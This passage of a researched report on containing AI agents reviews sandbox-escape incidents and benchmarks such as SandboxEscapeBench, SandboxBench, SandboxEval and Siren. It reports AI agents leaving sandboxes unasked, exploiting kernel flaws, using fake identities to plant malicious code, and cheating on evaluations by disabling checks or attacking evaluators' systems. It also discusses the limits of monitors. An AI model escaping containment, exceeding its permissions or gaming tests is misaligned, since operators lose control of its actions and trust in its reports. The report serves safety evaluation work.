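By that standard, some of the incidents are good evidence of ability. OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown flaw in the proxy that confined them, which shows that AI agents can do this. The Mythos Preview test was a single run, but Anthropic had closed the boundary and the model needed several steps to get through it. A confused model would be unlikely to do that by luck. One success doesn't show how reliably the model could repeat it, or whether it would have escaped a stronger sandbox.

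A serious incident can also justify action before anybody knows how often such incidents happen. On 23 July, Anthropic first found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, before it had identified a single incident. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company later judged Mythos 5's conduct in UK AISI's tests to be severe as well. Using fake identities to get malicious code into a real project is alarming even if a model rarely does it.

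Summerfield and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the stakes shouldn't change how researchers assess evidence, because accepting weaker evidence for frightening claims encourages groupthink. They are right about the assessment, but deciding to act doesn't require as much confidence as accepting a claim. In the invented example above, there was a 27% chance, given the report from an unchecked sandbox, that the model could beat a sound one. That chance is easily high enough to justify closing the connection and testing the model properly, though far too low for anyone to announce that the model can escape a sound sandbox.

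Incidents can also expose behaviour that ordinary testing has missed. Anthropic says it found no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release checks. It had seen milder versions of the same faults, such as a model searching for users' credentials during a task. But it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems, and it has since added one.

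The investigation also led Anthropic to reconsider a decision it made while training Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model. One practised on tasks that it couldn't complete legitimately, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other didn't train on these tasks and had some other changes to its rewards. It did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

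## What should a containment benchmark measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers can give to many agents, many times, under the same conditions. It lets them know the state of the sandbox's boundary and count the runs in which nothing went wrong, information that was mostly missing from the incidents. Two agents can be very different yet have the same "escape rate", the figure people usually want from a benchmark.

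Suppose two agents each leave their sandbox in 2 of 100 runs. Agent A tries to leave only in those two runs, while Agent B tries in all 100. Agent B would become far more dangerous if its developer made it more skilled. With Agent A, the developer would first want to know what was unusual about those two runs. The escape rate also depends on the sandbox, and it doesn't show whether anybody noticed the agents leaving.

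An escape rate therefore mixes four quantities, which call for different experiments:

| Quantity | What researchers vary | What they hold fixed | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: can an agent cross a given boundary when asked? | The agent: its model, its tools and how long it may work | The boundary, its weakness and the instruction to get out | How strong a sandbox this agent needs |
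| Propensity: does an agent cross the boundary unasked? | The model, the task and the wording of the prompt | An opening that every agent in the test is able to use | Whether to release the model, and what instructions to give it |
| Sandbox strength: how well does a given sandbox hold against a given agent? | The sandbox's design and settings | The agent, or a list of actions that a script tries | Which sandbox to use, and what to repair first |
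| Detection and response: does anybody notice a crossing and stop it? | The monitor and the response to its alarms | A set of runs containing both crossings and harmless work | Whether to rely on monitoring, and how many false alarms to accept |

### Why one score can't replace another

Propensity can change a great deal while capability stays the same. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on. One of those papers describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which researchers count the unrequested actions agents take during harmless, authorized tasks. When the researchers removed the sentence stating what the agent was authorized to do, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The change in wording gave the agent no new skill, though the unrequested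 actions weren't necessarily boundary crossings.

Conversely, an agent that is unwilling to try can look unable. In SandboxEscapeBench, the container benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 escaped about half as often as the older GPT-5. The researchers suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 stopped issuing commands before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, so its score probably understates what it could do.

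A developer also can't assume that good behaviour in one model will carry over to a more capable one. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. It has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task.

*SandboxBench*, part of the public Inspect Evals collection of AI tests, has 15 challenges that users can run on their own sandbox. Eight involve escaping a container, three involve exfiltration (getting data out past a network restriction), and four involve finding planted credentials. Each challenge ends with the verdict "Escaped" or "Contained". According to the documentation, "Contained" can mean that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent didn't successfully attempt it. A sandbox that has held against a weak or reluctant agent may therefore still fail against a more capable or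 more willing one.

One way around this is to test the sandbox without an agent. *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler et al., 2025) uses 51 small programs that imitate what malicious code might do, such as reading sensitive information, changing files, contacting outside machines or shutting down the computer. Dyff, a platform for testing AI systems, blocked every attempt at outside communication, while all of them succeeded on an ordinary research laptop. The programs also found keys and network addresses exposed inside Dyff's container, which prompted Dyff's developers to review the settings.

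That comparison of the two environments is clear and doesn't depend on any model's behavior or ability. But a fixed list of actions can't reveal a route that isn't on it, and Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't cover every kind of attack. It also can't show whether an agent would try to use the laptop's open connection.

None of these results shows whether an operator would detect a crossing. SandboxEscapeBench has no monitoring, so an agent that would set off every alarm at a real company scores as well as one that would go unnoticed. Detecting a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm hours before agents left their container, but nobody stopped them in time.

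### The threat model

A containment benchmark needs a threat model to give its scores a definite meaning. The threat model treats the agent as an attacker and specifies what access it has at the start, what it knows, what counts as getting out, and which attacks are out of scope.

Marchand and colleagues describe their test setup in unusual detail. The agent starts with a command line inside a Linux container, usually with administrator rights in that container. It has a network connection but no search tool. It is told that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness the container has. It succeeds if it reads a file on the host. The benchmark excludes attacks on the hypervisor or hardware, and persuading a human to help. The results therefore apply to a motivated attacker in an unmonitored container with a planted weakness, and Marchand and colleagues warn against reading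 the scores as the likelihood of a break-in at a well-defended company.

SandboxBench defines escape more strictly than SandboxEscapeBench. The agent must write a particular file on the host. An agent that could read everything on the host but change nothing would count as having escaped in SandboxEscapeBench, but not in SandboxBench.

The information in the prompt matters at least as much. SandboxBench's medium-difficulty prompts contain hints about techniques and file locations. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, passed five of the seven escape challenges in the detailed results, the same five that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed. With the hints, the task may be closer to following directions than to finding a weakness, which would explain why such different models got the same score. The benchmark has a harder setting without hints, but its documentation includes no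 results for it.

Some leaks don't count as an escape under either definition. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. Somebody worried about agents recognizing that they're being tested would want to count this as a containment failure, even though the agent didn't need to read or write anything on the host.

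The definition matters even more when nobody has asked the agent to leave. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) introduced Anthropic's Siren test, which gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful outside. Anthropic counts reaching outside separately from "misaligned use", which is use of outside material that no reasonable reading of the task would allow (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). The newest Claude models reached outside in roughly a fifth to a third of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in under 2%, and a headline could present either figure as the escape rate.

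The attacker can be someone other than the agent. Rashidi describes the rules of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest that offered prizes for breaking Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Contestants had to attack through something they controlled, such as a web page or a project file, while the agent did an ordinary task. The rules excluded attacks that required the agent's permission checks to be off, and tricks that only made the model produce forbidden text. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products. Those results help a company decide whether its staff can safely open strangers' code, but they don't show whether the agents would break out on their own.

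### Task validity and outcome validity

Even with a precise threat model, the benchmark's tasks may not measure what its builders intended. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible faults into failures of task validity and failures of outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the success signal appears if and only if the agent accomplished the task.

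Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an agent succeed without the ability being tested, or when the task is impossible even for an agent that has the ability. Outcome validity fails when the scorer passes a bad result or rejects a good one.

Zhu and colleagues turned these ideas into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has a part for each kind of validity and a part on reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. Researchers still use the checklist. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies its three parts to a new benchmark and names the lack of a human comparison as the main gap.

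One of the faulty benchmarks was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the scorer checks that the booking is unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes these tasks, and it scored higher overall than an agent based on GPT-4o. A test of sandbox strength has the same weakness if it counts a lack of escapes as success, because an agent that does nothing makes every sandbox look secure.

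In a containment test of capability, task validity requires that the planted weakness works and is the only way to the flag. Builders can check that the weakness works by running a reference solution, a script known to solve the task, as Marchand and colleagues did for every task. Ruling out other routes is harder, and they still found four they hadn't intended.

Unsolvable tasks lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on SandboxBench. The model passed 11 of the 15 challenges, or 73%. According to the documentation, it failed one because the container lacked files needed for the attack, and another because the service it was supposed to query didn't exist in the test setup. The third failure was on a baseline challenge with no planted weakness. Only the fourth came from the difficulty of the technique. Without the other three, the score would be 11 of 12, or 92%. Neither percentage is an escape rate,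 though, since three of the 11 passes only required the agent to find credentials planted inside its environment.

While repairing CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents attack web applications, Zhu and colleagues found a kind of shortcut that could easily affect containment tests. In one type of attack, the agent had to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server, but the scorer only checked whether anything had contacted it. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers became suspicious. The agents could contact the server directly because they were on the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed this route.

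The checklist also recommends clearing everything left over from one task before starting the next. If agents in a benchmark could leave notes for each other, as OpenAI's did in July, a later agent's success would partly reflect an earlier agent's work.

A secret flag on the host gives good outcome validity if the agent can't guess it or find a copy elsewhere. SandboxBench's escape challenges use a separate container to check that the right file, with the right contents, has appeared on the host, so an agent can't pass by claiming to have escaped. The exfiltration challenges seem easier to pass without exfiltrating anything. The agent is supposed to send a secret to an outside website that repeats whatever it receives, and the scorer searches the agent's output for that secret. But according to the documentation, the secret is stored in a file inside the sandbox, so an agent could apparently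 pass by printing the file.

A benchmark can score success correctly and still miss other important effects of the agent's actions. Zhu and colleagues advise checking the parts of the environment that shouldn't have changed as well as those that should. In the Mythos Preview test, a scorer that checked only for the email to the researcher would have missed the model's unrequested posts on public websites.

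These definitions fit tests of capability best. A propensity test measures how often agents cross the boundary when they can, so it needs an opening that all of them can use. Otherwise a low rate might only reflect a lack of skill. Tests without an agent have other problems with outcome validity. For safety, Rabin and colleagues replaced the most destructive actions in SandboxEval with checks of whether the program had the permissions to carry them out. They concede that these checks indicate a risk without proving that the real action would work.

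### What the published tests cover

| Test | Capability | Propensity | Sandbox strength | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SandboxEscapeBench | Yes, this is its main purpose | No, the agent is told to escape | Only for containers with the planted weaknesses, unless users adapt it | No, there is no monitoring |
| SandboxBench | Yes, though the published results come from prompts with hints | No, the agent is told what to achieve | Yes, if users supply their own sandbox and a capable agent | No |
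| SandboxEval | No, there is no agent | No | Yes, against 51 scripted actions | No |
| Siren | No, the sandboxes are weak on purpose | Yes, this is its main purpose | No | Partly, since Anthropic also used it to test a check on agents' actions |

The wider literature has a similar imbalance. Rashidi puts six of the 39 papers in a category for escape and adversarial benchmarks. One of them, RedCode, tests whether agents will write or run code known to be risky, so it measures something closer to caution than to skill at escaping. Another five papers propose ways to isolate agents, and six propose finer-grained permissions. None of those 11 compares an isolation design with a permission system on a shared benchmark, so an engineer can't tell from them which would stop more attacks.

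Most of the defences have also been tested only against their designers' own attacks. Results can look much worse with settings from real projects. In a study that Rashidi cites, researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

Detection has received the least attention. Rashidi's survey puts only one paper in its category for recording and judging what agents have done, although it gives each paper a single category, so others may also touch on the subject. That paper describes Agent-Sentry, which compares an agent's actions with a record of its normal behaviour. It stopped 94.3% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs continue, which means it would interrupt about 49 in every 1,000.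 The figure for harmless runs is as important as the one for attacks, because a monitor that blocked everything would stop every attack.

Cross (2026) writes in a news report, *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, that Claude Code's automatic check on actions blocked 96% to 100% of cases of misaligned use. Those figures come from offline replays, in which the check judges actions from earlier runs. A recorded agent can't respond to a block by trying another route, so the check may do less well against a live agent.

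## How does SandboxEscapeBench work, and what has it found?

SandboxEscapeBench measures capability by testing whether an agent that is trying to escape from a container with known weaknesses can do so. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute published it in March 2026 and added results for newer models in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

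UK AISI calls SandboxEscapeBench the first benchmark to systematically evaluate whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. That is a little generous, because SandboxBench, a smaller test in the Inspect Evals collection, covers several of the same weaknesses and seems to be older. But the detailed results for SandboxBench cover only three models, all with hints in the prompt, while SandboxEscapeBench has results for thirteen models, with repeated runs of every task and no hints in the main results.

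### A container inside a virtual machine

To test an escape properly, researchers have to let it succeed, so they need somewhere safe for the agent to end up. SandboxEscapeBench runs the container inside a virtual machine, which acts as the container's host, and stores the flag in a file on that host. An agent that gets out of the container can read the flag but still can't reach real infrastructure.

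This arrangement also lets the builders plant weaknesses that would be reckless on a real machine. To test a kernel flaw, for example, they can give the virtual machine an outdated kernel with that flaw without endangering anything else. Marchand and colleagues say the outer layer has no known vulnerabilities. They must mean the barrier around the virtual machine, since some of the virtual machines have flawed kernels on purpose. The test's safety depends on that barrier, although an agent looking for the flag has no reason to attack it.

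The code is public, and users can run the outer virtual machine on their own computer or on Amazon's cloud service.

### The 18 tasks

Each of the 18 tasks has its own weakness in one of three layers of software. Orchestration software, such as Kubernetes, starts and manages containers across many machines. The engine and runtime, such as Docker, create and run containers on a single machine. The kernel is the lowest layer.

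Some of the weaknesses are misconfigurations, and the others are published flaws in the software itself. The table sorts them by whether the paper lists a public vulnerability number for the task.

| Layer | Tasks | Misconfigurations | Published flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Engine and runtime | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Kernel | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 8 | 10 |

The misconfigurations include containers with far more privileges than they need, containers that can access the controls of the software that manages them, and host folders that containers can write to. UK AISI notes that these mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools, improvised test setups and quickly built prototypes.

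The published flaws date from 2016 to 2024, so an up-to-date machine should have none of them. No task requires a zero-day. The paper lists a public source for every weakness, and a model may well have been trained on some of those sources. An agent that solves a task may be partly remembering a known technique, as a human professional would.

### Difficulty ratings

A security expert rated each task from 1 to 5 and estimated how long it would take a professional who knew about container escapes and could look things up online.

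| Level | What the task requires | Tasks | Estimated time for a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Using an obvious misconfiguration directly | 3 | Under 10 minutes |
| 2 | A well-known technique and little searching | 3 | 10 to 30 minutes |
| 3 | Knowledge of a particular weakness, or several steps | 7 | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| 4 | Research into a complex published flaw | 2 | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
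| 5 | Deep understanding of the kernel or runtime | 3 | 1 to 2 hours |

The difficulty levels track the knowledge a task requires more closely than the time it takes. Three level-3 tasks are estimated to take one to two hours, longer than either level-4 task.

To check the ratings, two more experts rated all 18 tasks without seeing the original scores. The three sets of ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.816, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Each pair of experts gave the same rating to between 9 and 11 of the tasks, and never differed by more than two levels. The ratings are good enough to separate easy tasks from hard ones, but the difference between neighbouring levels is rather uncertain.

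The times are also only experts' estimates, which are weaker evidence than measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks.

### What happens in a run

The prompt presents the agent as an assistant to an ethical security company, with permission to do whatever the challenge requires. It states where the flag is but not what is wrong with the container. The agent has two tools, a command line and a way to submit an answer. If it sends a message without using either tool, the software prompts it to continue. A wrong answer doesn't end the run.

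In the first round, Marchand and colleagues gave nine models five runs at each task. They obtained 803 of the expected 810 runs. Each run had a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, but some took much longer. In one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried several routes that didn't work before it found the excess privilege its container had. Its first program for using that privilege failed, and it needed 47 commands in all to get the flag. More than a tenth of the successful runs by Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 took over 100 messages.

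### The first results

The table shows the share of runs in which each model got the flag. The brackets give a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in a limited number of runs.

| Model | All tasks | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% (40–60%) | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% (39–59%) | 100% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% (30–50%) | 100% | 17% |
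| GPT-5-mini | 28% (19–38%) | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% (19–37%) | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% (11–27%) | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% (9–24%) | 47% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% (10–25%) | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10% (5–18%) | 30% | 0% |

The best two models are indistinguishable, with the same interval of 26% to 56% at level 3. No model succeeded at level 4 or 5, according to the main text. Smaller models often managed the most direct escapes, but their scores fell quickly when a task needed more steps. GPT-5-mini, for example, got the flag in 93% of its level-1 runs and 53% of its level-2 runs. GPT-5.2 scored unexpectedly low, probably in part because it tended to give up early.

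GPT-5 scored 50%, but its results were close to all or nothing. It solved eight tasks in every run and a ninth in four runs out of five, and it never solved the other nine. The score therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5 has an even chance of escaping from a given container, and it depends heavily on the mix of tasks the builders chose. A model that always solved levels 1 and 2 and failed everything else would score 33%, but it would score 50% if the benchmark had half as many harder tasks.

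The kind of weakness explains much of this pattern. GPT-5 escaped in 39 of its 40 runs against misconfigurations but in only 5 of 49 against published flaws. Opus 4.5 escaped in all 38 of its misconfiguration runs and in 6 of 46 against published flaws, according to the paper's table of results for each task. The other seven models never escaped through a published flaw. Rashidi writes that the benchmark found capable frontier models can locate and exploit the planted weaknesses. In the first round, that was true of the misconfigurations but of very few of the published flaws.

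Estimates of how long an expert would need were worse at predicting which tasks the models could solve. UK AISI writes that no model solved the hardest scenarios, which it estimates would take an experienced professional one to two hours. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both solved two level-3 tasks with the same time estimate, and both failed every run of another level-3 task that the expert expected to take about 30 minutes. The results therefore don't show a cutoff in expert time beyond which agents can't escape.

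### The update

The updated paper lists five newer models: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Its results table covers all but Opus 4.7. The last two columns below regroup those results by kind of weakness, with Opus 4.5 included for comparison.

| Model | Runs that got the flag | Tasks solved at least once | Success against misconfigurations | Success against published flaws |
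|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52% (42–63%) | 10 of 18 | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% (54–74%) | 15 of 18 | 90% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% (55–75%) | 14 of 18 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 68% (57–77%) | 14 of 18 | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84% (76–91%) | 18 of 18 | 98% | 74% |

The leading models had little room to improve on misconfigurations, so almost all of the gain came from published flaws. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Marchand and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview has saturated the benchmark, meaning that its score is too close to the maximum for the benchmark to show much further progress. It did worst on a task in the orchestration layer, which it solved in one run out of five. All 14 of its failed runs ended with the sandbox crashing, so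 a future model might score higher just because it is more careful with its environment.

#### Why Opus 4.5 has three different scores

Opus 4.5 scores 49% in the paper's first results, 52% in the appendix and 56% in the update. The first two figures seem to differ because errors interrupted some runs. Forty-four successes would be 49% of the 90 planned runs and 52% of the 84 that the appendix appears to count.

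Opus 4.5 solved 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, so the 56% is almost certainly a share of tasks rather than runs. The paper calls it a share of "samples", its usual word for runs, but compares it with Mythos Preview's 100%, which is also the share of tasks solved at least once. The improvement is large on either measure, from 56% to 100% of tasks or from 52% to 84% of runs. Comparing the 49% with the 100% would mix the two measures and exaggerate the improvement.

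The appendix also lists two successes for Opus 4.5 in five runs of a level-5 kernel task, but the main text reports no successes at that level. This may be because Opus 4.5 found an unintended way to solve that task during development, though the paper doesn't make the connection. Without those two successes, Opus 4.5 would have solved 9 tasks, or 50%.

#### How much of the gain comes from the models

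Marchand and colleagues also gave the newer models a budget of 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the earlier 2.5 million. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview therefore reflects both a better model and a larger budget, and the headline figures don't show how much each contributed.

The paper also compares how quickly models saturated SandboxEscapeBench and other tests. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%. But Opus 4.5 had already solved more than half of the tasks in SandboxEscapeBench, so Mythos Preview had fewer than half left to solve. The benchmark also counts a task as solved after one success in five runs, which makes high scores easier to reach. A model with a 20% chance of success in each run would have about a 67% chance of solving the task at least once. That is the right way to count if the worry is an attacker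 who can keep trying, though it doesn't measure reliability.

The newer results also cast some doubt on the difficulty ratings. Mythos Preview got the flag in 87% of its level-5 runs but only 30% of its level-4 runs. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 all had some success at level 5 and none at level 4. Both level-4 tasks are in the orchestration layer, and one of the additional experts had rated them both level 3.

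The kernel task that caused the discrepancy over Opus 4.5 may be part of the explanation. It accounts for 14 of those three models' 19 successes at level 5. According to the paper's appendix, the agent had access to a ready-made program for exploiting the intended flaw in that task. If the program was still there in the scored runs, the task was considerably easier than its rating suggests.

### What the scores leave out

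The public tasks cover only known weaknesses, and the builders planted every one of them. UK AISI says it restricted the public release for security and to protect the integrity of the evaluation, presumably because models could learn the solutions to published tasks during training. Marchand and colleagues add that the benchmark gives little help to malicious users, who could already tell a model to escape onto a real machine with no second sandbox around it.

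The benchmark therefore measures how well agents find and use an existing weakness. An agent in a carefully configured container with current software would need a zero-day to escape. OpenAI's agents found one in July 2026, but it was in a package proxy, not a container. The escape of 19 July is much closer to what the benchmark tests, because the agents used a published kernel flaw to get out of a container.

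Nobody tries to stop the agent during a run either. Marchand and colleagues studied only the step from the container to the host, and a real break-in might involve many others. Their scoring accounts for detection only by counting a run as a failure if the agent crashes the sandbox, partly because a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the agent's access.

The lack of defenders probably makes agents look more dangerous than they would be at a well-monitored company. The simplicity of the agents has the opposite effect, but the two effects may not cancel out. The agents worked in a basic loop of reasoning and commands, without web search, lasting memory or a separate planning system, and Marchand and colleagues expect that more elaborate designs might score higher. They give no specific reason for keeping the agents simple, but one benefit is that every model had the same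 prompt and setup, so differences in configuration are unlikely to explain the differences in score.

Eighteen tasks also can't cover every way of setting up a container. The paper acknowledges this but says its tasks are based on real classes of weakness.

### What the results mean for people who use containers

Marchand and colleagues recommend that agent developers treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which regards a hypervisor as the bare minimum and advises using a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

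The results support only part of that recommendation. They show that a leading model can easily escape a container with a common misconfiguration, and that by spring 2026 an unpatched container was not much harder to escape. As the paper says, developers can fix both problems without abandoning containers, by configuring them tightly and installing updates promptly. The benchmark has no task in which the container is sound. SandboxBench includes one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape, but that is a single result from an older model.

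The stronger argument for a second barrier is that developers often don't know whether their container is secure. The benchmark's builders left unintended openings even though they were working on container security at the time. UK AISI takes this as evidence that such gaps are easy to introduce.

### After saturation

The paper's results stop at Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so they don't include Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which were involved in the incidents of July 2026. The public tasks would probably show little about such models except whether they crash the sandbox less often.

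UK AISI has kept a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. Models are less likely to have seen the solutions to these tasks, and if the tasks are harder, they could still distinguish between the newest models. The newer Siren test from O'Rahilly and Kaviani can't compare how skilled those models are at escaping, because it measures whether agents leave weak sandboxes without being asked. A harder public test of skill would need weaknesses that are harder to find or use, and publishing those would be riskier than publishing misconfigurations that every container specialist already knows.

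## How can a benchmark separate an agent's skill from a faulty environment?

A faulty environment can raise an agent's score through an unplanned opening that makes a task too easy, or lower it through a broken set-up that makes a task impossible. The two faults can also hide each other. Suppose an agent has the skill to solve 10 of a benchmark's 20 tasks. If broken set-ups block three of those 10, and unplanned openings let the agent pass three of the 10 it lacks the skill to solve, it still scores 10 out of 20, and nobody has a reason to look for a problem.

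Such faults are common. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments and spent about a month overhauling them. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and loopholes that let a model earn its reward without doing the work. A benchmark has the same basic parts as a training environment: a task, a sandbox and an automatic scorer.

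One fault can also lead to the other, because an agent that can't find the intended route often looks for a different one. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a hacking test that a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage, though AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A score of zero on that test would not have measured the model's skill at the intended task.

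### Planted weaknesses and reference solutions

Evaluators can interpret a success more easily if they know in advance what is wrong with the sandbox. Marchand and colleagues left zero-days out of SandboxEscapeBench because a fixed set of planted, documented weaknesses gives every agent the same test. The documentation also lets them compare what an agent did with the steps the escape was meant to require. But the sandbox may still have weaknesses that nobody planted. An outdated kernel, for example, usually has flaws besides the one the builders chose it for.

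A reference solution addresses the opposite fault, an unsolvable task, by showing that a solution exists. Marchand and colleagues also ran a version of the benchmark in which they gave the model the solution script to run with the usual tools. A failure in that version would probably come from the tools, the sandbox or the scorer, since the model no longer has to find the solution.

A working script doesn't guarantee that every later run is solvable. The target machine may fail to start, as it did in OpenAI's 2024 test of o1. The prompt may also be faulty, as it was in some of AISI's July runs, and a script can't detect this because it doesn't use the prompt. AISI is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

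### Unintended solutions

While developing SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues found that models had got the flag by four unplanned routes. Two used misconfigurations of the virtual machine around the container, and two used published kernel flaws other than the one the task was about. The researchers closed each route before the main tests.

Some of the four routes undermine the benchmark more than others. If a model gets in through a careless setting in the virtual machine, its success is weak evidence that it can exploit the container's planted weakness. A model that exploits a different kernel flaw from the intended one has still shown skill at exploiting kernel flaws, though the task's difficulty rating no longer applies. The paper describes unintended routes as a threat to validity in one place and the use of a different approach as positive evidence of capability in another,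 and both can be right, depending on the route.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has studied the problem more broadly. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its builders implemented it. It divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where the model satisfies the scorer without achieving the task's purpose.

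CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for both kinds of cheating. The table gives lower bounds on the share of transcripts in which a model succeeded by cheating.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Looked up flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
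| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

An extra 4.8 points could matter a great deal on a hard benchmark. If the true success rate were around 10%, they would inflate it by almost half. Marchand and colleagues cite success rates of only 10% and 13% from the original CVE-Bench paper, though these aren't directly comparable with CAISI's results because CAISI tested other models on its own version of the benchmark.

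CAISI's definition of cheating doesn't depend on whether the model knew it was doing something wrong. CAISI's *Background* argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for whether a measurement is valid. AISI uses a narrower definition, under which a model cheats if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach its goal. The four routes in SandboxEscapeBench subverted the measurement, so CAISI would count them as cheating. They probably weren't cheating under AISI's definition, because the prompt permitted the agent to do anything necessary to complete the challenge.

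It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more often. CAISI cites an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat, but it found no clear trend with capability and suggests that training methods matter more. Even if more capable models cheat no more often, they may find shortcuts that are harder to spot.

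### Reading the transcripts

Someone has to read an agent's transcript to find out how it succeeded. Marchand and colleagues checked the transcripts of successful escapes against the intended route. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, though its reviewers could have missed some.

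People can't read everything when runs last for hours, so evaluators increasingly use other models as reviewers. In its own search for cheating, described in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI found that reviewer models became much more reliable once they were given the intended solution. Without it, they had mistaken legitimate ways of finding a hidden flag for cheating. CAISI started with reviewers that flagged too much, had people check the results, and refined the instructions. It also combined the verdicts of several models, which reduced the effect of one reviewer's occasional mistakes.

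Asking the agent whether it cheated works less well. In AISI's experiments, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

The transcript reviews in SandboxEscapeBench have two gaps. Marchand and colleagues' Claude reviewer refused to judge some transcripts, especially where it classed the attack as harmful, and those are among the ones that most need checking. The reviewer models' detailed analysis also covers only the first nine models in the study, so the paper doesn't show how many of Mythos Preview's 76 successes followed the intended route. All 76 were still escapes from a container, but the model's high success rate against published flaws would be weaker evidence of skill if it often found an easier way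 out.

Checking the route may also miss an agent that looked up the intended solution, since it then follows the steps the builders had in mind. This could happen in SandboxEscapeBench even though it has no search tool, because its containers are online and the models that CAISI caught on Cybench had searched the internet with ordinary coding tools. Whether this counts as a fault depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A real attacker can read published research, but a benchmark that allows it doesn't measure unaided skill.

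### Sandbox crashes

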